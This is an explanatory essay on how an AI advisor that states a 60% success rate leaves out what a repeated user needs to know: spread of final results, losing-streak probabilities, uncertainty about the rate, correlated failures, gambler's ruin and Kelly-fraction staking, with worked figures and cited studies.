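# Communicating the Spread of Outcomes and the Risk of Losing Streaks in AI-Generated Advice

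## What a stated probability tells and leaves out

Risk communication is the study of how to tell people about uncertain outcomes so that they can act on the information. Doctors and weather forecasters have long had to do this, and AI systems that give advice now do too. The message is often a single percentage. Suppose an AI advisor recommends investments and tells a user only that its recommendations succeed 60% of the time. Each one wins or loses £100, and the user follows 100 of them. The user would also want to know how much money the 100 recommendations will bring in, how likely an overall loss is, and how bad the losses might get along the way.

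These questions matter in practice for AI advice because one system can advise the same person repeatedly. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports a survey of 4,000 people by the data company JD Power, in which 40% had used AI in the previous three months to help manage their finances. Anthropic sampled about 639,000 conversations with its AI assistant Claude from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they themselves should do, and money was among the common subjects.

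### The basic terms

A *probability* is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) for how likely an event is, so 60% is 0.6. People have long disagreed about what the number refers to in the world. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, sorts the rival accounts into "groupist" ones, which attach a probability to a collection of cases, and "individualist" ones, which attach it to a single event. This section starts with the simplest groupist account, in which a 60% chance of success means that if the advisor kept making recommendations of the same kind for a very long time, the share that succeeded would settle near 60%. Even this account rests on an assumption, because nobody can observe an endless series.

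The *expected value* of a decision is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For one recommendation it is 0.6 × £100 − 0.4 × £100 = £20, and for 100 of them it is £2,000. Each recommendation either gains or loses £100, so none returns exactly £20.

An *outcome distribution* lists every possible result of a decision or series of decisions and the probability of each. For one recommendation, the list has two entries. For two recommendations, it has three: a gain of £200 with probability 0.36, no change with probability 0.48, and a loss of £200 with probability 0.16. For 100 recommendations, it has 101 entries, running from a loss of £10,000 to a gain of £10,000 in steps of £200. The *spread* is how much the results differ from one another. If every recommendation instead paid exactly £20, 100 of them would have the same expected value of £2,000 but no spread.

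Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 to get 0.36 is valid only under *independence*, which means that the result of one recommendation does not change the probability that another succeeds. Investment tips can easily violate this condition. In the extreme case, all 100 recommendations are bets on the same event, such as a rise in one share price on one day. Each still has a 60% chance of success and the expected value is still £2,000, but the user either gains £10,000, with probability 60%, or loses £10,000, with probability 40%. An advisor who says "60%" is right whether the recommendations are independent or all depend on the same event, but the user's prospects differ greatly between the two cases.

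The *final result* is the total gain or loss at the end of the series, and the *path* is the order in which the gains and losses arrive. With 60 successes and 40 failures, the final result is a gain of £2,000 in any order. If all 40 failures came first, the user would be £4,000 down before winning anything. If all 60 successes came first, the user would be £6,000 up and then lose £4,000 of it. Both orders are extremely unlikely, but they show why someone with savings of £3,000 needs to consider the path as well as the final result, since the first order would use up those savings before any success arrived.

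*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, one can collect all the recommendations that an advisor gave a 60% chance of success and count how many succeeded. An advisor that fails is doing something wrong, but Dawid shows that passing guarantees little. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but has no skill at telling wet days from dry ones. Dawid therefore also requires calibration within subsets, and this forecaster fails on the odd days, when it always rains. Similarly, recommendations stated at 60% could succeed 75% of the time for shares in large companies and 45% of the time for an equal number of shares in small ones. Calibration concerns probabilities taken one at a time, so it doesn't show whether outcomes are independent. An advisor whose recommendations succeed or fail together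 in batches of 100 can be perfectly calibrated over many batches.

### Three readings of "60%"

A probability for a single event does not specify a *reference class*, the group of people or occasions among which the event is counted. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients on the antidepressant Prozac of a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have such a problem, but many patients understood that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. People can misread weather forecasts in the same way. Meteorologists who announce a 30% chance of rain mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow, so tomorrow may well stay dry. A listener who thinks it will rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the region, wrongly takes rain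 to be certain.

The advisor's 60% leaves room for similar confusion. A user can take it as an answer to any of three questions:

- How often does the advice work across everyone who follows it?
- How will my own series of 100 recommendations go?
- How sure is the advisor of the 60%?

The figure best answers the question about all users, as long as the advisor names the reference class. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, prefer "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" to "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The second sentence leaves out the people and the period, so a reader may assume it means "in my lifetime". To meet this standard, an advisor would have to say something like "Of all the recommendations I gave to all users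 last year, 60 out of 100 had made money a month later."

To judge how their own series of recommendations might turn out, a user needs a distribution of final results and, if their means are limited, some account of the gains and losses along the way. Deriving these from the figure for all users requires an assumption about independence, as the batch of identical bets showed, and the assumption that this user is like the others. Suppose the advice works 70% of the time for half the users, perhaps because they can hold an investment for years, and 50% of the time for the other half, who need their money back sooner. The advice works 60% of the time across all users, so an advisor that states 60% is calibrated. But over 100 recommendations, the expected gain is £4,000 for users in the first half and zero for those in the second.

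There is also no single obviously correct group in which to place the user. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a Statistics examination. One could estimate Karl's risk of failing from the share of his other examinations that he fails, from the share of other students who fail Statistics or, if he can resit without limit, from his own attempts at that paper. Each choice has a sound justification, but the answers will usually differ. Similarly, the advisor's records with all users, with this user and on this type of investment give different figures, and an honest advisor could report any of them as "the" probability. Matching the user more closely on age, savings and plans does not solve the problem, because the matching group shrinks with each added detail until it contains only the user.

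How sure an advisor is of a probability depends on the evidence behind it, so an estimate of 60% can be well supported and one of 95% poorly supported. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while her best estimate of 20% on another day might be very uncertain for lack of data. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to express the likelihood of an event in fixed terms ("likely" covers 55–80%). It treats their confidence in that judgement as a separate matter, which depends on things like the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

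Everyday English also has different phrases for uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about chance events. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, point out that "I'm 75% sure" sounds natural for a question such as whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, while "there is a 75% chance" sounds natural for coin tosses. The choice of phrase could matter a good deal to someone who follows advice repeatedly. "I am 60% sure that this strategy works" suggests a single judgement that, if wrong, is wrong every time, while "each recommendation has a 60% chance of being right" suggests that each one succeeds or fails independently.

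### Chance in the outcome and uncertainty about the chance

Statisticians call the unpredictability of a coin toss *aleatory* uncertainty, and the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describe the first as what we can't know and the second as what we don't know but could find out, at least in theory. They also use a coin to show that we can be unsure of several things at once. We may not know which side landed up, whether the probability of heads is exactly ½ (a coin that starts heads-up lands heads-up about 51% of the time), or whether the coin is an ordinary one, since someone could have supplied a coin with two heads. For the advisor, the corresponding doubts are whether the next recommendation will succeed, whether the rate is really 60%, and whether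 a steady rate with independent results describes these investments at all.

Even professionals sometimes confuse a chance with doubt about that chance. Dawid discusses an argument by Hart and colleagues, who study assessments of violence risk, about a card game in which a player wins on any suit but diamonds. They accept that the chance of winning one deal is 75%, but put a margin of error of 12–99% around it. With a full, well-shuffled pack, the 75% is not in doubt. All the uncertainty is in the draw, and on one deal the player's success rate can only be 0 or 100%. An advisor that answered "how sure are you of the 60%?" by describing how much results vary would make the same mistake in reverse.

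For a single decision, it may hardly matter whether the advisor's success rate is known or uncertain. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates this with a coin that may or may not be fair. For a single toss, doubt about the coin and the luck of the toss combine into one uncertainty about the result. Similarly, suppose the advisor thinks its true success rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. The probability that its next recommendation succeeds is then ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6, the same as if the rate were known to be 60%, so a user placing a single £100 bet has no reason to care which is the case.

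Over 100 recommendations, the user does have a reason to care whether the 60% is firm. If the rate is 50%, the expected total is zero; if it is 70%, the expected total is £4,000. The average is still £2,000, but the spread is wider than it would be with a firm 60%, and an overall loss is far more likely. The arithmetic is the same as for the two halves of the user population above, but here the extra spread comes from doubt about one rate instead of a difference between people. Luck tends to even out over a long series of independent recommendations, but an error in the rate does not, because it affects every one of them.

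If the user doesn't know the advisor's success rate, the outcomes are also no longer independent from the user's point of view. In Dawid's example, a coin of unknown bias lands heads 75 times in 100 tosses. A sensible bettor then puts the chance of heads on the next toss closer to 75% than to 50%, so the earlier tosses carry information about the later ones. With the advisor's two possible rates, 50% and 70%, one failure raises the probability of the 50% rate from 0.5 to 0.625 and lowers the chance that the next recommendation succeeds from 60% to 57.5%. One success instead raises that chance to about 61.7%. Bruno de Finetti proved more generally that anyone who considers the order of the results irrelevant must reason as if there were some long-run rate, perhaps unknown, and as if the results were independent once that rate is known.

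A firm 60% and an even chance that the long-run frequency is 50% or 70% give the same probability for the next recommendation but different probabilities for the results of the next hundred. This is true even if all uncertainty is personal and one kind of probability can express it, randomness included, as *It's all in your head* (2026) argues in a debate about fine-tuning. On that view, someone who knows that an outcome has a long-run frequency of 60%, and regards the repetitions as interchangeable, must give the next case a probability of 60%, so there is no need to distinguish a second kind of uncertainty. This seems right as far as it goes, but that person still has to assign probabilities to whole series of results, and a stated 60% for the next case doesn't determine them.

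The line between chance and missing knowledge also depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss counts as random only until someone knows the full physical state of the coin, and concludes that the distinction is clear only within a given model of the situation. Whether a company's share price rises after its results come out is a matter of chance to an advisor that has only past prices, but partly a matter of missing knowledge to one that could have read the accounts. So an advisor that calls the remaining 40% "chance" is making a claim about how much anyone could have found out, and a user may fairly question that claim.

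Whether an AI advisor can indicate how uncertain its probabilities are depends partly on how it calculates them. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the common type of machine-learning predictor that produces one probability distribution for each case. Such a predictor relies on a single hypothesis about how outcomes arise and cannot represent uncertainty about that hypothesis. Its 60% looks the same whether it is based on a hundred thousand past recommendations or a dozen.

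## How spread, losing streaks and cumulative risk follow from a probability

The simplest way to turn the advisor's 60% into an outcome distribution for 100 recommendations is to assume that the results are independent and that every recommendation has the same 60% chance of success. Statisticians call such a series *Bernoulli trials* and describe the results as i.i.d., short for "independent and identically distributed". A percentage alone cannot justify this assumption. *Bernoulli Trials*, a chapter from a University of Wisconsin statistics course, gives three ways in which trials can come to be i.i.d., and the first is that "we have decided to assume" it. If the assumption holds and the user stakes £100 every time, regardless of their wealth, the 60% determines the whole outcome distribution.

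### The spread of final results

On a single recommendation, a success leaves the user £80 above the expected £20, and a failure leaves them £120 below it. The *standard deviation*, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the expected value. Here it is √(0.6 × 80² + 0.4 × 120²) = √9,600, or about £98. When results are independent, their squared standard deviations add up, so the standard deviation for 100 recommendations is √(100 × 9,600), or about £980. The expected gain is 100 times larger, at £2,000, but the spread is only 10 times larger.

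The *binomial distribution* gives the probability of each possible number of successes. Any particular order of 60 successes and 40 failures has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, and there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such orders. Multiplying the two shows that a gain of exactly £2,000 has only about an 8% chance, even though it is both the expected value and the most likely result.

The user loses money overall if 49 or fewer recommendations succeed. The probabilities of 0 to 49 successes add up to 1.7%. The user has a further 1% chance of breaking even, with exactly 50 successes. In about 97% of cases the final result lies between £0 and £4,000. A user who follows only ten recommendations has a 17% chance of an overall loss, even though the stated probability of success is still 60%.

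### The longest losing streak

With a 60% success rate, the chance that the next five recommendations all fail is 0.4⁵ = 0.01024, or about 1%. The chance of five failures in a row somewhere in 100 recommendations is much higher, about 46%, because a streak can begin at many points in the series.

| Failures in a row | Chance that the very next recommendations all fail | Chance of such a streak somewhere in 100 |
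|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 99% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 80% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 46% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Multiplying the 1% by the 96 places where five failures could begin gives 98%, which is far too high because a streak of six failures contains two overlapping sets of five, and a streak of ten contains six. MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Run* avoids this double counting by counting only the starts of streaks. A streak can start at the first recommendation or immediately after a success, so the expected number of streaks of at least five failures is 0.01024 × (1 + 95 × 0.6), or about 0.59. The probability of at least one such streak is lower, because some series contain two or more.

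The mathematician Abraham de Moivre posed the exact problem in 1738, and his example was a run of three heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, which has probability 65/128. Malinovsky (2020), in *A note on the closed-form solution for the longest head run problem*, sets out a later solution that works one trial at a time. Let y(n) be the chance that n recommendations include at least five failures in a row. It is zero for fewer than five recommendations, and y(5) is 0.01024. When the user follows one more recommendation, a first streak can finish at exactly that point only if three things have happened:

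- The series had no streak up to six recommendations before the new one.
- The next recommendation succeeded.
- The five after that, including the new one, all failed.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the amount to add:

y(n+1) = y(n) + (1 − y(n−5)) × 0.6 × 0.4⁵

At first, each extra recommendation adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a losing streak, which reaches 4.1% after ten recommendations. Later increases gradually get smaller because more series already contain a streak, and the chance reaches 45.9% after 100. A spreadsheet can do the whole calculation in one column.

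Schilling (1990), in *The Longest Run of Heads*, uses a different recursion, which counts orders instead of adding probabilities. Fazekas, Karácsony and Libor (2010), in *Longest runs in coin tossing*, prove it for a biased coin. Suppose we want to count the sequences with no streak longer than three failures. If a sequence has three or fewer failures, every order qualifies. Otherwise, it must open with zero, one, two or three failures and then a success. The rest is a shorter sequence under the same limit, so the counts for long sequences are sums of counts for shorter ones. For example, five failures and three successes can occur in 56 orders, and 40 of these have no streak longer than three failures.

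Suppose a user's 100 recommendations end with 60 successes and 40 failures, which gives the expected gain of £2,000. About 45% of the possible orders still contain five or more failures in a row. The user can therefore infer almost nothing from an average final result about whether they went through such a streak.

For a quick estimate, Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, offers an argument that needs no recursion. About 60 of the 100 recommendations succeed, and a losing streak can start after each success. In about 24 of these cases the next recommendation fails. In about 9.6 of them at least two fail in a row, in 3.8 at least three, in 1.5 at least four and in 0.6 at least five. The longest streak is typically near the length at which this expected number passes one, which is between four and five. If q is the chance of failure, the expected number of streaks of length R or more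 is about n(1−q)q^R. Setting this equal to one and solving for R gives

R = log(n(1−q)) / log(1/q)

For the example this is log 60 / log 2.5, or about 4.5.

*An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs* (Gordon, Schilling and Waterman, 1986) shows how far the true average lies from this estimate. It treats each streak as a continuous random length rounded down to a whole number. Before rounding, the longest of many such lengths exceeds R by 0.577/ln(1/q) on average, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. Rounding down lowers the average by about 0.5. For the advisor, the corrected average is 4.47 + 0.63 − 0.5 = 4.60, compared with 4.61 from summing the exact probabilities.

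They also give the variance of the longest streak, π²/(6 ln²(1/q)) + 1/12, apart from a very small fluctuating term. The standard deviation here is about 1.4 failures. The expression does not include the number of recommendations, so the longest streak is as predictable over a million recommendations as over a few hundred. The average longest streak is about seven failures over 1,000 recommendations, and ten times as many recommendations add only about 2.5.

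The full approximate distribution is less reliable for short series than these averages suggest. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, Fazekas and colleagues compared it with exact results and with 20,000 simulated series. They judged it poor for up to 250 tosses and good from about 1,000. An advisor doesn't need it for 100 recommendations, because the exact recursion is easy to run.

Streaks of this length can look like evidence that something has changed. Schilling gives the example of the Seattle Supersonics basketball team, which won 41 games and lost 41 in the 1990–91 season. Its longest winning streak and longest losing streak were both six games. For 82 tosses of a fair coin, the formula gives a longest streak of heads or tails of about 6.4. People trying to write down a random sequence rarely include runs that long. A user who sees five failures in a row may conclude that the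 advisor has stopped working, although an unchanged 60% advisor produces such a streak in nearly half of all series of 100.

### When the success rate is uncertain

All these figures assume that the true rate is 60%. If it is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, the advisor should still state 60%, but the figures change. The chance of an overall loss after 100 recommendations is 46% at a rate of 50% and about 1 in 100,000 at 70%. These average 23%, compared with 1.7% when the rate is certain to be 60%. The standard deviation of the final result rises from £980 to about £2,220.

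| Recommendations followed | Expected gain | Chance of overall loss if the rate is 60% | Chance of overall loss if the rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | £200 | 17% | 21% |
| 100 | £2,000 | 1.7% | 23% |
| 1,000 | £20,000 | below one in a billion | 24% |

With a firm rate, an overall loss becomes less and less likely as the user follows more recommendations. With the uncertain rate, the chance of a loss never falls below 21% after the tenth recommendation and approaches 25%, because half the time the user has an advisor whose long-run average gain is zero. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for the average of a normally distributed quantity. The variance of that average never falls below the part that comes from not knowing the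 true mean.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. Two forecasters both put the probability of tails on the next toss of a coin at 1/3. One thinks each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The other thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that it always lands heads. The first gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, or about 0.4%, and the second gives it 1/3. A test can distinguish the two forecasters only if it looks at their *joint predictions*, the probabilities they give to whole sets of outcomes, and not just at their predictions for single tosses.

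In the advisor's case, uncertainty about the rate affects moderate streaks less than it affects the final result. The chance of at least five failures in a row in 100 recommendations rises only from 46% to 48%, because the higher chance at a 50% rate (81%) and the lower chance at a 70% rate (15%) nearly cancel out. Longer streaks are affected proportionally more. The chance of eight in a row rises from 3.6% to 8.7%, and the chance of ten from 0.6% to 2.2%.

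The user can at least reduce uncertainty about the rate by watching the results. Mittal and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that always lands the same way, though nobody yet knows which way. Each has a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. One toss reveals how the second coin will always land, but no number of tosses makes the fair coin's next result more predictable.

The user's case lies in between. A single failure is weak evidence about the rate, but if the first five recommendations all fail, the probability that the true rate is 50% rises from one half to 93%, and the chance that the sixth succeeds falls to 51%. As long as the rate stays the same throughout, only the total number of failures matters, so five in a row in the middle of a long record are no more informative than five scattered ones.

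An advisor's overall track record may not reveal the problem. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Half of such scans might show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, with the model unable to tell them apart. Or every scan might be truly ambiguous. The model is calibrated in both cases, and one label per scan can't distinguish them. Labels from two independent doctors can, because the doctors always agree in the first case and disagree half the time in the second.

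The same check could apply to the advice that works 70% of the time for half its users and 50% for the other half. Two recommendations to the same user would then have the same result in 54% of cases, against 52% if the rate were 60% for everyone. Detecting this gap at twice its standard error would take a pair of results from each of about 2,500 users. With longer records from each user, far fewer users would be needed.

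*The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that most machine-learning methods designed to represent uncertainty were not significantly better than an ordinary neural network at predicting one outcome at a time, but their performance differed clearly when they predicted ten outcomes jointly. A good score on single probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a system could give a user a sound distribution for a whole series.

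### When failures come together

An uncertain rate is one way for results to become *correlated*, meaning that one failure makes another more likely. Two results with a correlation of 0 are unrelated in this way, while two with a correlation of 1 always succeed or fail together. If every pair of recommendations has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the final result is £980 × √(1 + 99ρ). The even chance that the rate is 50% or 70% gives a correlation of only 0.042, but this more than doubles the spread. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about £3,200. At 1, where all 100 recommendations are bets on the same event, it is £9,800.

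Failures can also cluster in time, for example when a market fall affects several recommendations in a row. If a recommendation fails 60% of the time after a failure and about 27% of the time after a success, 40% of recommendations still fail over a long series, so the advisor's 60% probability of success is still right. Losing streaks start less often, about 16 times in 100 recommendations instead of 24, but after each failure the chance that the streak continues is 60% instead of 40%. The expected number of streaks of at least five failures rises from about 0.6 to about 2, and the chance of at least one rises from 46% to 90%. The chance of an overall loss also rises, from 1.7% to nearly 7%.

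Mathematicians have also solved the longest-streak problem for *Markov chains*, series in which each result depends only on the one before it. Samarova (1981), in *On the length of the longest head-run for the Markov chain*, derived a formula for long series, and *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (2022) contains recursions for the exact probabilities. An advisor that knows how strongly its failures cluster can therefore calculate its risk of a losing streak. But the 60% doesn't show this clustering, so the advisor would have to look at the order of its past results.

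The success rate may also change during the series. *Longest run for q-binary trials* (2026) covers trials whose success probability changes by a constant factor from one to the next. In a simpler case, the first 50 recommendations succeed 70% of the time and the last 50 succeed 50% of the time. The expected gain is still £2,000, and the chance of an overall loss is slightly lower than with a constant 60%, because the spread is a little narrower. But the chance of at least five failures in a row rises from 46% to about 59%, and most of that risk falls in the second half.

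Dependence can work in the user's favour when one recommendation tends to succeed where another fails. Wen and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends two out of four films and aims for the viewer to enjoy at least one. The viewer is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type is almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the second type has the opposite tastes. Films 1 and 2 therefore each have a 50% chance of success, while films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance. A system that ranks films by their individual probabilities picks films 3 and 4, which leaves a more than 10% chance that the viewer enjoys neither. Films 1 and 2 together are almost certain to include one the viewer enjoys. Combining investments that do badly in different circumstances can narrow the spread in the same way, even if none of them has the highest chance of success on its own.

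### Risks that accumulate

Sometimes a single occurrence is what matters, such as a flood, a serious side effect or a fraudulent investment. *Cumulative risk* is the chance that such an event happens at least once over many exposures. It is easiest to calculate from the opposite case, in which the event never happens. If the event has probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance of avoiding it every time is (1−p)^n, so

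cumulative risk = 1 − (1−p)^n

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of staying dry for 30 years, and so a 26% chance of flooding at least once. Adding the yearly chances gives 30%, which is too high because it counts cases with floods in more than one year repeatedly. The error is small when the total is small but grows with time. Over 100 years the sum is 100%, while the true figure is 63%.

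The formula also helps explain the losing streaks. If the user divides 100 recommendations into 20 blocks of five, each block has about a 1% chance of containing only failures, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.01024)²⁰, or about 19%. The remaining 27 percentage points come from streaks that cross from one block into the next.

Uncertainty about the probability affects the chance of at least one flood differently from the chance of an overall loss. Suppose the house is equally likely to have a yearly flood risk of 0 or 2%, depending on a survey that nobody has done. Its stated risk for the coming year is still 1%. Compared with a known 1% risk, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years falls from 26% to 23%, while the chance of two or more rises from 3.6% to 6%, because the floods are concentrated in fewer cases. If 1% of houses flood every year and the others never do,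 the 30-year risk for a house picked at random is still only 1%. Applying the formula to an average over dissimilar people or places therefore overstates the chance that one picked at random is ever affected, and understates the risk to the most exposed.

### What an advisor would have to state

Wen and colleagues prove that someone who chooses actions using an accurate joint distribution of the relevant outcomes will do nearly as well as the available information allows, whatever the decision. An advisor need not list the probability of every possible sequence for a user, or a program working for the user, to reconstruct that distribution. It would have to state the following:

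- **The number of decisions and what each can gain or lose.** The chance of an overall loss is 40% for one recommendation and 1.7% for 100, and both figures assume that a failure costs as much as a success brings in.
- **The success rate, with its reference class and period.**
- **How far the true rate could be from the stated one.** This requires more than a remark that the figure is uncertain. "It could as easily be 50% as 70%" is enough to calculate the 23% chance of loss.
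- **How strongly the results depend on one another.** A correlation would serve, as would a plain description such as "most of these recommendations will fail together if interest rates rise".
- **Whether the rate changes over time or after a failure.** Without this the user can't work out the likely length of a losing streak, even if the advisor has described the final result correctly.

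## Stake size, drawdown and ruin

If an advisor succeeds 60% of the time, about 46% of series of 100 recommendations will contain five or more failures in a row. The harm from such a streak depends on the stake, even though the 60% figure is equally accurate at any stake. Suppose a user with £3,000 in savings starts with five failures. At £100 per recommendation, the user loses £500, a sixth of the savings, and five later successes make up for it. At £600 per recommendation, the user loses all £3,000 and has nothing left to stake.

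### Fixed stakes and ruin

With a fixed stake, ruin comes when failures outnumber successes by the number of stakes the user holds in reserve. Mathematicians call the problem of finding its probability *gambler's ruin*. Let p be the chance of success and q the chance of failure, and let r be the chance that a user who never stops will at some point be one stake below the starting level. The first recommendation may fail, with probability q, and then the user is there at once. If it succeeds, the user is one stake up and has to fall by two. Falling by one stake has probability r wherever the user stands, so falling by two has probability r². This gives

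r = q + p × r²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and q/p. The chance of being one stake down within n recommendations starts at zero and climbs as n grows until it reaches the smaller solution, so the smaller one is correct. If success is more likely than failure, that is q/p. Otherwise it is 1, and ruin is certain in the end. A user with a reserve of k stakes has to fall by one stake k times, so

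chance of ruin = (q/p)^k

With a 60% chance of winning, q/p is two thirds. If the user with £3,000 stakes £600 at a time, the reserve is five stakes and the chance of ruin is 13%. At £300 the reserve is ten stakes and the chance is 1.7%, and at £100 it is 30 stakes and the chance is about 1 in 190,000.

The 13% chance of ruin is much higher than the 1% chance that the first five recommendations all fail, because ruin does not require an unbroken streak. A user is also ruined by six failures in the first seven recommendations if the one success comes among the first five. Almost all of the risk falls within the first 100 recommendations, because users who survive the first 100 have usually built up a large reserve. The chance of ruin is 12.9% over the first 100 and 13.2% over an endless series.

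The formula assumes that the success rate is known. If the rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, a user with five stakes in reserve has a 32% chance of ruin within 100 recommendations instead of 13%. With ten stakes, the chance rises from 1.6% to 16%. The long-run chance of ruin is at least one half for any reserve, because ruin is eventually certain if the rate is 50%.

### Stakes as a share of wealth

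A user can avoid ruin in this strict sense by staking a share of current wealth, so that the stake shrinks after each failure. If the share is f, a success multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a failure multiplies it by 1 − f. *Portfolio Optimization for Binary Options Based on Relative Entropy* gives the result for a bettor who starts with wealth W and has S successes and F failures:

final wealth = W × (1 + f)^S × (1 − f)^F

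Over a long series, successes make up a share p of the total, so wealth grows at an average rate per recommendation of

g = p × ln(1 + f) + q × ln(1 − f)

Staking more raises the gain from each success but makes each failure harder to recover from. The growth rate peaks where its slope, p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), is zero, at f = p − q. This share is called the *Kelly fraction*, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published the idea in 1956. If recommendations succeed 60% of the time and a success gains as much as a failure loses, the Kelly fraction is 20%, and staking it makes wealth grow by about 2% per recommendation.

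The table applies the formula to a user who starts with £3,000. Half of users do better than the median result and half do worse.

| Share staked | Loss from five failures in a row | Growth per recommendation | Median wealth after 100 | Growth if the true rate is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.9% | £7,200 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 41% | 1.5% | £13,500 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 2.0% | £22,500 | zero |
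| 40% | 92% | −0.2% | £2,350 | −4.5% |

Halving the stake from 20% to 10% keeps three quarters of the growth and cuts the loss after five straight failures from 67% to 41%. A 40% stake leaves the typical user with less than they started with, although the expected value of their final wealth is £6.6 million. A few extremely lucky series account for nearly all of that average, so a user who knew only the expected value would choose badly.

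### Drawdown on the way to growth

Someone who always stakes the same share of their wealth and never borrows does not go bankrupt, at least if money is infinitely divisible, but they can still lose much of it. At a 20% stake, the Kelly fraction here, four failures in a row take away 59% of their wealth. About 80% of series of 100 contain such a streak, so at least that share of users staking 20% would see their wealth more than halve at some point. At a 10% stake, an unbroken streak has to reach seven failures to more than halve their wealth, and only about 9% of series contain one that long.

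Recovery is slow because the stakes shrink along with the user's money. After five failures at a 20% stake, the user has to triple what is left, which takes about 55 recommendations at the long-run growth rate. Recovering from five failures at a 10% stake takes about 35.

Geboers and Depaire (2023), in *A Rational Risk Policy?*, report a result by the mathematician and investor Edward Thorp for a smooth approximation to this kind of betting. A person who stakes the full Kelly fraction has a 50% chance that their wealth will at some time fall to half its starting level, and a person who stakes half that fraction has a 12.5% chance. Drawdown is measured from the highest level so far, so a drawdown of half is more likely. Geboers and Depaire simulated 1,000 series of 250 trades, in which half the trades won 1.25 times the amount at risk and the other half lost the whole amount. The stake that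 maximised growth was 10% of wealth, and at that stake 989 series had a drawdown of more than half. At 5%, 428 did, and at 2%, only two did.

They then kept the average result per trade the same but varied the size of the gains and losses. In the most extreme version, where a rare loss could be many times the intended size, a 2% stake led to a drawdown of more than half in 282 series instead of two. The growth-maximising stake fell to around 2.5%. The chance of success was 50% throughout, so an advisor that stated it correctly would still have left out the information a user needs to choose a stake.

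### When the stated probability is wrong

The last column of the table shows the case where the advisor believes its rate is 60% but the true rate is 55%. The right stake is then 10%, and a user who stakes 20% gets no growth and bears larger drawdowns than expected. If the true rate is instead 65%, the best stake is 30%, but a user who stakes 20% still gets 88% of the possible growth. Staking too much therefore does more harm than staking too little, which is one reason professional gamblers commonly stake only part of the Kelly fraction.

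Calibration offers limited protection here. Suppose again that the true rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, so 60% is the right probability to state. The average growth rate at a 20% stake is still 2% per recommendation. But after 100 recommendations, the median user's £3,000 has shrunk to £390 if the true rate is 50%, or grown to more than £1 million if it is 70%. A user who lowers the stake as failures mount up can lose less if the rate is 50%.

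The right stake also depends on whether the recommendations are independent. If the advisor makes five recommendations at once and all are bets on the same event, 20% is the right total stake for the five. A user who puts 20% on each has staked everything on a single 60% chance.

### Whether growth is the right aim

Supporters of the Kelly fraction can cite a theorem that, as a series of bets gets longer, the probability that someone who stakes this fraction ends up ahead of someone who stakes any other constant share approaches 1. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted this in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), but he rejected the conclusion people had drawn from it that the Kelly fraction must be best, or nearly best, for anyone who faces a long enough series.

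His argument concerns *utility*, a number for how much a person values a given final wealth. Maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which suits a person who values every doubling of wealth equally, whether from £1,000 to £2,000 or from £1 million to £2 million. A more cautious person might have a utility of −1/wealth, so that losing half hurts twice as much as doubling helps. Final wealth is a product of independent factors, one for each recommendation, so the average of 1/wealth is a product too, and this person can find the best share for each recommendation separately. For the 60% advisor it is about 10%. A bolder person whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake 38%. Neither calculation depends on the number of recommendations, so neither answer moves towards 20% as the series gets longer.

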